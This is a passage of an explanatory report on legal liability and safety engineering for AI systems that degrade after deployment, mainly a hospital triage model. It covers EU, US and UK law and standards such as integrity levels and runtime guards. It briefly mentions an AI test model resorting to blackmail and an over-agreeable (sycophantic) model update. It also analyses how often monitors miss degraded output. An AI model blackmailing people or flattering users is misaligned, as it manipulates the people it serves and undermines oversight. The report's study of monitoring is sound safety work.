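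The Omnibus also now lets deployers process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm people. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A hospital could use such data to check whether an update had made ratings worse for one ethnic group, but the law expressly creates no obligation to check.

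The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Article 26. These could settle what monitoring means when a developer's instructions are vague. Data-protection law, medical-device law and negligence law still apply. In the UK, which has no equivalent of Article 26, these laws are the main sources of a hospital's duties.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado came closer than any other US state to writing a general duty of care for AI into law. Its 2024 act, which the legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes as the country's first comprehensive state AI law, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and deployers to assess the systems' impact every year. The state dropped both requirements before the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New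 Framework*.

The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the developer xAI could delay it. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

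Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and the circumstances in which they should not use it, and must provide instructions for monitoring it. They must also give notice of any update that they know, or should know, is likely to affect the system's performance materially. But the law doesn't expressly require the deployer to follow the monitoring instructions or to suspend a system that is going wrong. The deployer's main duties are to individuals:

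- It must tell people that it uses an automated system in the decision.
- If the decision goes against them, it must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- It must let them correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must not simply default to the system's output.

Suppose an update makes a landlord's screening model reject twice as many suitable tenants. Each rejected applicant can ask for a review, and some may get the flat after all, but those who don't ask get nothing. The landlord has no express duty to notice the increase. It must keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include version numbers, which an investigator could later use to connect the extra rejections with the update.

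Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, deployers will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, which may be longer than the degraded state lasts. The state's draft rules, which had a hearing on 26 October, propose more detailed standards for human review.

The law would hardly affect the triage desk. It exempts most hospitals, because the federal health-privacy law HIPAA already covers them, and it exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Hospitals would still have to tell patients in general terms that they use such technology, and the full duties would apply when they used it for hiring.

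### Medical devices and banks

Federal law on medical devices places most continuing duties on the manufacturer, but hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Like the EU's rule on serious incidents, this duty depends on harm to a patient, not on a rise in the error rate. It also applies only to software that is legally a device, which excludes some software that advises clinicians if they can check the basis for its advice themselves.

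US bank regulators describe model monitoring in much more detail. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, recommends checking whether each model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The guidance recommends the same for models bought from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. A bank that followed this advice would be looking for something very close to a degraded state.

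The guidance doesn't cover language models, however. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults but not a language model that summarises loan applications. It isn't binding even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of a model makes the bank unsafe or breaks the law.

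Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that banks are still generally expected to manage the risks of language models. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use generative AI, so more specific guidance may follow. In the EU, by contrast, Article 26 covers a bank's high-risk language model, but a bank that complies with the EU's rules on internal governance in financial services automatically satisfies the monitoring duty. A European bank may therefore need no AI-specific monitoring beyond what financial law already requires.

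### Bills in Congress

Much of the debate in Congress concerns developers of the most advanced models, and rules on testing those models before release would not tell a hospital what to monitor afterwards. Two bills introduced in 2025 would affect deployers more directly, but neither had become law by early December 2026. The Algorithmic Accountability Act comes closer to a duty to monitor for degraded states, because it would require large companies to assess the automated systems they use for critical decisions, such as those about health care, jobs or loans, and to keep testing how well the systems perform. The AI LEAD Act would make a deployer liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

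### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah has instead tried relaxing its rules for one company at a time in return for supervision. A pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

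Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with the company and the state's licensing division, lasts 12 months and states that it does not endorse the system. Patients who are physically harmed can still sue under any law the agreement leaves in place.

The early stages are good at catching a system that is bad from the start. During the first 100 cases, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient uses it. These cases also begin to establish a rough baseline. If 2 of the first 100 prescriptions are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. With 10 errors in 500, the range narrows to about 1 to 4 per cent.

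The schedule is weaker against a system that gets worse later, because the physician checks a smaller share of prescriptions as more patients are treated. After a faulty update at patient 50, the physician would still check every prescription, but after the same update at patient 5,000, only a weekly sample. Suppose that by then the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and two or more errors lead to an investigation. If the error rate rose from 2 to 8 in 100, the sample would trigger an investigation in only about 48 per cent of weeks. A fault that lasted two weeks would have roughly a one in four chance of going unnoticed, and about 32 patients would receive a wrong prescription over those two weeks, 24 more than usual.

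Checking more cases would improve those odds, but some errors might not appear in the record. If the system settled on an answer too early and never asked about an allergy, the record could look complete to the physician without mentioning the allergy.

Nolla's system is also limited to choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This restriction reduces the damage a degraded state can do, even if no one notices the fault, and may justify lighter checks than a triage system would need. The agreement also includes the company's safety protocol, so the physician's reviews need not be the only safeguard.

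An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, uses a similar schedule. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10 per cent. The pilot met opposition from doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter of concern signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

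Counting by drug class has the advantage that full review restarts when the system begins handling medicines for which it has no record. A new version of the model has no record either, so a schedule designed to catch later degradation would also return to full review after each significant update, and relax only once the new version had established a good record. This schedule would still miss faults that arose without an update, or that the developer had not noticed and so could not announce.

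## How does product liability deal with a fault that comes and goes?

Product liability is strict, so it suits a fault that even a careful developer might miss, such as a bad update that lasts one night. But it falls mainly on the product's maker and seldom on the deployer. The patient must also prove that the product was defective, which is hard if the fault has disappeared by morning.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a product substantially changed by a software update counts as new, so a triage system already in use could come under the new rules after a major update.

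### When a deployer counts as the maker

The Directive makes the manufacturer liable, and the manufacturer of an AI system is normally its developer. A hospital that rents a triage model and uses it as instructed is not a manufacturer, so an injured patient would have to claim against it in negligence. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system and so presents itself as the maker.
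- It develops the system for its own use, for example by building a triage tool around an open-weight model.
- It substantially modifies someone else's system, outside that developer's control, and then puts it into service.

The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) justifies its branding rule on the ground that a company that puts its name on a product gives the impression of taking responsibility for it. This justification appears in the recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the law.

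Product-safety law defines substantial modification. For high-risk AI, *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act treats a system as new if its intended purpose changes, or if a change may affect its compliance with the Act. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage system has probably modified it substantially. Retraining a triage model on the hospital's own records might also be a substantial modification, but if the developer authorised the retraining, the change stays within the developer's control and the developer remains liable. Keeping one session open all night is a use of the product rather than a modification, and the developer has to allow for uses it could reasonably foresee, including some careless ones.

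A hospital that becomes a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the system it had not changed. If the hospital retrained the model and a fault in the developer's servers then corrupted the answers, the hospital would have a good defence.

Several companies can be liable for the same injury. If a software firm builds a triage system on another company's foundation model and the model is defective, an injured patient can claim full compensation from either company. Another party's failure does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the developer owes the patient the same amount even if the hospital should have noticed the fault. National law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. Poor monitoring could therefore cost the hospital money even if the patient sues only the developer.

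### Is a temporary fault a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. This definition does not require the fault to be permanent: a car whose brakes fail one day in twenty is unsafe, even though they work on the other days.

Language models are harder to judge than brakes because they make errors even when they work normally. If the public is entitled to expect nothing better than the baseline of 2 bad ratings in 100, a patient harmed by a baseline error has no claim under the Directive, even though most errors are of this kind. A rise to 8 in 100 looks much more like a defect.

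In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem with heart devices sold by Boston Scientific, including pacemakers from a group with a raised risk of failure. It held that a court could treat any device in such a group as defective without showing that the patient's own device had the fault. The European Parliament and Council kept this rule in the recitals for products from the same production series. By analogy, a patient could argue that every copy of a faulty model version was defective while it ran, whether or not the fault appeared in a particular conversation. The argument might even work for Anthropic's server fault, which affected only some requests, since most of the pacemakers would presumably have kept working too. It would not prove that the fault caused the patient's injury.

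Under the Directive, a warning that a system can make mistakes does not make a defective system safe. A product that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection may also be defective, and the same reasoning should apply to a triage model that keeps issuing ratings after it loses access to patients' records. However, replacing a bad version with a better one does not by itself show that the old version was defective, so a developer can roll back an update without conceding that the update was defective.

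A developer's best objection may be that the patient is complaining about information, which the Directive does not cover as such, although it does cover AI systems, including those that customers rent through the cloud. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gives the same advice resembles the newspaper more than a pacemaker does. But the chatbot produces its answer by running software, and the Directive's recitals name AI systems as products that can cause damage through their execution. A court would probably treat a dedicated triage system as a product, but the outcome for a general chatbot is less certain.

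### Faults that begin after the sale

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence would defeat many claims about degraded states, because the model may have passed every test on the day a hospital bought it.

The Directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service still within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to send updates, so a developer that runs its model on its own servers retains control as long as it offers the service. Faults like OpenAI's over-agreeable update and Anthropic's server and compiler faults would fall within this rule if they injured someone in future.

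A manufacturer has another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. Anthropic identified its faults within weeks of starting to investigate, which suggests the defence would fail for similar faults. It might succeed for a degraded state that no researcher had yet described or knew how to detect.

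### Which losses count

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

The Directive's recitals exclude pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim. A woman could claim for her injury if a biased triage model rated her heart attack as minor, but she could not claim if a biased screening model refused her a flat. A client who lost a lawsuit because the law firm's model invented court decisions could not claim either. The Directive therefore gives little protection in several of the high-stakes uses where negligence law is also weak.

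### Which countries have adopted the new rules

EU countries must write the Directive into their national laws by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

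Germany has since passed its law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the bill had passed that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

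National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the Directive. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted rules that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the Directive's presumptions about proof.

### The UK and the United States

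The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, and lawyers generally take "goods" to mean physical things. A patient in England harmed by a model that the hospital rents over the internet would probably have to rely on negligence. If the same model ran inside a bedside monitor, the patient might have a strict liability claim for the monitor. Northern Ireland, however, must adopt the new EU rules by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

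In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

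That distinction could help a person harmed by a degraded state. A claim that "the chatbot told me to wait until morning" is about content, but the same message could be evidence for a claim about design, that the developer let conversations run to lengths at which its safeguards stopped working. The ruling has limited authority, however, because it came from a trial court at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

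American strict liability covers commercial sellers as well as manufacturers, so a company that sells a chatbot under its own brand could be liable for another developer's model. But most courts do not treat hospitals as sellers of the devices they use in treatment, because patients come to them for a service. The same rule would probably protect a hospital that uses a triage model.

### Warnings after the sale

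A maker that discovers a danger after selling a product may have to tell its customers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an American seller has this duty if a reasonable seller in its position would give a warning. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk.
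3. It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The maker of a thirty-year-old lawnmower may not know who owns it, so the second and third conditions can defeat a claim against the maker. A developer that rents out a model knows which accounts use it and can write to all of them in minutes. If it learns that an update has made triage ratings worse, the burden of sending a message is small compared with the risk. Not every state recognises this duty to warn, and those that do generally do not require the seller to recall the product unless a regulator orders a recall or the seller has volunteered one.

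English negligence law can require more. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), the manufacturer knew that wheels had come off a number of its Austin Allegro cars. It warned its dealers but did not recall the cars already on the road, and the court held it liable. A developer might be making a similar mistake if it posted a notice for software engineers while hospitals kept using the faulty model.

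A developer's warning about a fault passes much of the responsibility to the deployer. A hospital may be able to argue that it could not have known about the fault before the warning arrived, but after that it has to explain why it was still using the model to rate patients. If nobody at the hospital reads the warning, it will help the developer's defence more than the patients, so the hospital needs someone on duty at all hours who can read such notices and switch the system off.

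### Proving a fault that has disappeared

Suppose a man with chest pain comes to the desk at night, the model rates him as non-urgent, and he dies in the waiting room. An hour later, the developer withdraws that night's update. Months afterwards, an expert for the man's family enters his answers into the current model, and it rates them as urgent every time.

The retest doesn't show that the model worked properly that night, because the expert tested a different version. It also doesn't show that the update caused the mistake, since a sound model can occasionally get a case wrong that it usually gets right. Even the original version might not repeat the mistake if the fault depended on which server handled the request or on what earlier patients had typed into the same session.

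In the invented triage example, much depends on establishing when the system was degraded. Of 10,000 urgent patients, 500 arrive while it is degraded, and it gives 8 per cent of them bad ratings, or 40. It gives bad ratings to 2 per cent of the other 9,500, or 190. A system that never degraded would have given 200 bad ratings in all, so the fault added 30. If the family cannot show whether the system was degraded at two in the morning, the chance that the fault caused the bad rating is 30 in 230, or 13 per cent. If a log shows that it was, the chance is 30 in 40, or 75 per cent.

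More generally, if the error rate rises from *b* to *d*, the fault caused (*d* − *b*) ÷ *d* of the errors in the degraded period. This share exceeds one half only if the error rate more than doubles. A fault that raised bad ratings from 2 to 3 in 100 could injure many people over a few weeks, but no patient could show from the rates alone that it probably caused their injury. The family must also show that an urgent rating would have saved the man.

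### How the EU Directive eases proof

Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has, so a developer might have to produce a timeline of its updates and error rates.

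These disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the claim, so they do not cover a deployer that the claimant has not sued. They leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If the family sues only the developer and the hospital holds the record of the conversation, the Directive gives the family no right to that record.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An answer full of stray characters might qualify, but a calm, well-written statement that the patient can wait would not.

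Under the recitals, a product that lacks the logging equipment required by law can count as breaking a safety rule, so the AI Act's logging requirements will help claimants once they take effect. The presumption concerns what the product was able to record, so it does not obviously apply when a hospital deleted logs that the product had recorded.

Claimants also get help where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They then have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and don't have to explain how the AI system works. But a claimant who knows only that one rating was wrong may fail even this easier test, given the 13 per cent figure. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions with its own evidence.

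### The malfunction doctrine

American courts reach a similar result through the malfunction doctrine. It lets a jury infer a product defect without proof of the specific defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. For example, if the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the driver does not have to identify the faulty part.

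In 2013 a federal court in California refused to dismiss before trial an elderly driver's claim that her Toyota Camry had accelerated by itself. Her experts could not identify the exact software fault, and the evidence suggested that some such faults would leave no trace. The court held that a jury could still infer a defect from the other evidence. Her experts had found weaknesses in the software that could cause that kind of acceleration, and she denied having pressed the wrong pedal.

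The doctrine is less useful against a language model because sound models also make mistakes. If a car accelerates by itself even once, that suggests a defect, because sound cars don't normally do this. But a sound model might get 2 triage ratings in 100 wrong, so one bad rating is very weak evidence of a defect. A cluster of bad ratings on the same night would be stronger evidence, but one patient's family may never learn about the other patients' ratings.

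Product liability may also not cover some AI developers, for instance when they release a model's weights for free or use a model only internally. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) therefore proposes adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. If a foundation model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

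The proposal would help most when the behaviour was outrageous, as when Anthropic's test model resorted to blackmail. A wrong rating for chest pain falls under the proposal's second half, and the parties would argue about whether it "clearly" fell short. The proposal concerns developers, and extending it to deployers would be harder to justify, because a bad update suggests a failure at the developer but is weak evidence of how carefully the hospital behaved. No court has to follow the proposal, and it would change which cases reach a jury more than which ones succeed.

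### Missing records in English courts

English judges can draw inferences from missing evidence, and the UK Legal Statement says this could extend to missing records of an AI system. The closest precedent is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which a seaman's estate claimed that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing. The company had a duty to measure the noise but had never done so. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain must run the risk of adverse findings, and the claim succeeded.

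If a hospital had a duty to monitor its triage model and kept no readings, a court could view the family's evidence favourably. But the family would still need some evidence. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another claim about noise at work, the Court of Appeal declined to draw an inference against the employer from the gap in its records, because the expert evidence suggested that the noise had not been excessive.

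### Which records would settle a claim

Good records can protect a careful hospital as well as help an injured patient. If the daily test was normal that morning, the version had not changed and the session was new, the hospital has strong evidence that the rating was an ordinary error. The most useful records are in different hands:

| Record | What it helps to show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
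| Exact model version and settings, with times | Whether an update came before the error | Developer; the deployer if the service reports them |
| The full conversation, including instructions and text left from earlier patients | What the model had to work with | Deployer |
| The server that handled the request | Whether a fault affected this patient | Developer |
| State of the link to patients' records | Whether information was missing | Deployer |
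| Monitor readings and daily test results | Whether the error rate had risen, and who could have known | Deployer |
| What the nurse saw and did | Whether a correct rating would have changed the patient's care | Deployer |
| Warnings and complaints, with times | When each company learned of the fault | Both |

A saved copy of the final rating is not enough, because the cause may lie in text from hours earlier. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can recompute the hidden states by running the saved conversation through the same weights, so it doesn't need to store them, unless the fault was in the hardware or software running the model. A hospital that rents its model has to rely on the developer to keep the old version, so the rental contract should specify for how long. Under the EU Directive, patients have three years to claim from when they knew or should have known about the injury,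 the defect and the company responsible, so the statutory six months of logs may not be enough.

### The European dispute over AI liability

The Product Liability Directive does not cover a hospital that merely uses a system carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims against such deployers easier. A patient could have established a hospital's fault by proving that it had not monitored a high-risk system as instructed, or had not suspended it when required. If that failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and the output had caused the harm, the court would have presumed that the hospital's fault caused the output. The hospital could have tried to rebut this presumption.

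The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over the issue in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe doesn't need more.

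The charger comparison supports a law Europe already has, at least for physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive treats AI developers like other manufacturers. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, because the AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. Reviving the 2022 proposal would most affect claims against deployers, because a hospital that ignored its monitoring instructions would have to disprove the link between that failure and the bad rating.

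## How do safety engineers and licensed professions handle degraded operation?

Safety engineers and aviation regulators decide in advance which faults and impairments require work to stop, which allow it to continue within limits, and who must check for them. Much of this approach also applies to the setup around a language model, such as its link to patients' records, its version and its sessions, but less applies to the model itself, because its failure rate can change with every update and it cannot reliably report its own condition.

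### Harm with and without a fault

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe. It also covers decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, so a triage model could in principle fall within it. As IEC (2022) explains, engineers specify both what a safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. In one example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

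ISO 26262, the related standard for road vehicles, also uses time limits. Engineers estimate how long a fault could last before it might cause an accident, and the car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time. A safe state is one that poses no unreasonable risk, such as a train standing still.

A patient with a bleed inside the skull may suffer lasting harm very soon after a bad rating. The example hospital handles 10,000 cases a month, or about 14 an hour. If a bad update degraded every case, a monitor that flags 80 per cent of them would take about six cases to raise five alarms. The hospital would need nearly half an hour to recognise the fault, and would then have to go back to the patients it had already rated.

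IEC separates random hardware failures, which come from parts wearing out, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, software, maintenance or modification. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of thousands of similar valves. A software mistake is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Most of a language model's failures are systematic. In a British study of 34 control-system incidents that IEC cites, more than 60 per cent had causes built in before the system entered service, and another 20 per cent came from changes made afterwards. If AI systems follow a similar pattern, a hospital should check most carefully for faults when it buys a system and each time the system changes.

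A system can also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. ISO 21448 deals with this problem in cars, where a working camera may still misread an unusual scene. Anthropic's misdirected requests were an ordinary fault, and the remedy was to find and fix it. But a model that settles on indigestion before the patient has mentioned taking blood thinners may be running exactly as its developer built it. In that case there is no broken part to find, so the hospital has to change how it uses the model.

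### Comparing the monitor with the weakest integrity level

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from SIL 1 (the weakest) to SIL 4. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives these limits:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
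| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The example monitor misses 1 in 5 degraded cases, so it reduces the risk only five-fold. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows failure on fewer than 1 demand in 10.

That figure also assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. IEC 61508 assesses the whole loop, from the sensor through the logic to the part that acts, which at the triage desk is a nurse. If nurses respond to nine alarms in ten, the arrangement protects 72 per cent of the patients rated while the system is degraded, and the risk reduction factor falls to about 3.6.

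Engineers normally apply these limits to functions needed about once a year or less. For frequently used functions, they count dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets the upper limit for SIL 1 at one such failure in 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. The example monitor would miss a degraded case about every 18 hours.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because a vessel may burst when its pressure valve fails to open, whereas the model's rating is still right about 92% of the time when the monitor misses a degraded case. Counting only the misses where the rating is wrong, the monitor would fail once every nine or ten days. That rate is still far outside SIL 1, and a better rate alone would not meet the standard, which also sets requirements for staff competence, design and management.

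Two weak checks might together reach SIL 1. The daily test on 100 past cases misses a degraded model on about 18 per cent of days. If its misses were unrelated to the monitor's, both checks would fail a patient treated during a lasting fault only 3.6 per cent of the time, within the range for SIL 1. But the misses may well be related. If an update damages the model's handling of pregnant patients, and neither the test cases nor the monitor's training data include such patients, both checks will miss the damage.

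The levels count only dangerous failures, so they do not limit false alarms. A monitor that flagged every patient would be useless, even though it would never miss a degraded case.

### Driving conditions and broken equipment

An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, a list of the conditions its maker designed it to drive in. The list may cover road types, speeds, weather and time of day. If a vehicle that wasn't designed for heavy snow encounters it, the vehicle has to hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe, even if all its equipment works.

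A hospital could write a similar list for its triage model: adult patients, languages the hospital has tested, a working link to patients' records, and one session per patient. Age and language are easy to check before the model starts. Some conditions are harder to recognise, such as a patient leaving out an important fact, and a list that depends on recognising them gives little protection.

The US federal regulation *§ 91.213 Inoperative instruments and equipment* (eCFR) generally forbids take-off with equipment that doesn't work unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list, which identifies parts that may be broken during flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how airlines write these lists in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). An aircraft that will not fly at night may not need its landing light, and one that will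 avoid icing conditions may not need its de-icing equipment. Any part that affects airworthiness but is not on the list must work, including obvious necessities such as wings and engines.

Permission to fly with a broken part comes with conditions and a deadline. An aircraft whose distance-measuring equipment has failed might have to stay below 24,000 feet. Depending on the item, the airline may have 3, 10 or 120 days to make the repair, not counting the day it found the fault. The FAA also counts an item as inoperative if it is "not consistently functioning normally" within its approved limits. This covers equipment that works most of the time, so it comes close to the idea of a degraded state.

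The conditions for degraded operation have to be specific. The FAA may refuse an airline's list that says only that an item may be inoperative "if alternate procedures are established and used". A hospital policy that nurses should use the model "with caution" while its performance is reduced would have the same weakness, because a nurse could not tell from it whether to follow a particular rating.

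Responsibility for the lists is divided. The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, a board of FAA specialists develops it, and each airline writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master but never looser. An AI developer could likewise publish a master list of the conditions it knows are dangerous, and each hospital could adapt it to its own staffing and patients. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes close to this by requiring deployers to follow the developer's instructions, but no authority approves the hospital's list as the FAA approves an airline's.

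### A simple monitor that can take over

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted component monitors a complex, untrusted one and takes control when a check fails. For example, an unmanned aircraft might use AI to fly but have to stay within a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks its position, and an ordinary guidance system steers it back if it crosses the boundary. Engineers can rely on these two systems to enforce the boundary without proving that the AI flies well.

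*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the case for this design, starting with the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Critical failures on an airliner must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and testing a single copy for that long would take around 115,000 years.

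Aircraft makers supplement testing by examining how a system works. If they have strong reasons before testing to think a design contains no faults, the same testing can support a prediction covering about ten times as long a period. Machine learning does not give engineers that kind of understanding, because training sets millions or billions of numbers by trial and adjustment. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify.

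The argument is strongest for rare catastrophes. A hospital that can accept 2 bad ratings in 100 doesn't need a billion hours of testing. If it tests the model on 1,000 past urgent cases and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 1 and 3 per cent. But that estimate holds only for cases like those tested and for that version of the model.

A guard cannot work reliably without accurate information. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have checked the car's plan against the same faulty classifications and predictions.

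Simple guards can also be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, imagine a car that identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, which could cause a rear-end collision. They suggest adding a safety system between the car's main system and the emergency system that would detect possible hazards earlier and change lanes. This middle layer may use machine learning because it is meant to reduce how often the emergency brakes are needed, and the brakes are still there if it fails.

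A hospital could build a crude guard from fixed rules that use only ticked boxes and measured vital signs. If a patient's blood oxygen fell below a set level, for example, the guard would mark them as urgent whatever the model's rating. It could raise a rating but never lower one. The guard would work the same way whether or not the model was degraded, so the hospital would not need to detect the degraded state to benefit. It would not help a patient whose danger signs were missing from the rules.

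Bias is harder to write into a rule, but the hospital can check for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a question with the person's race or gender changed and comparing the answers. If the system rated the same chest pain as less urgent when "man" was changed to "woman", it could withhold the rating and call a nurse. Sex sometimes matters medically, so a difference would be a reason to investigate, not proof of bias.

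The two researchers also argued in 2024 that language models have no model of the world and so make frequent errors that nobody can fix. That claim is open to dispute, and later models are much more capable. The case for guards does not depend on it, because a very capable model can still be impossible to verify by examining its internals.

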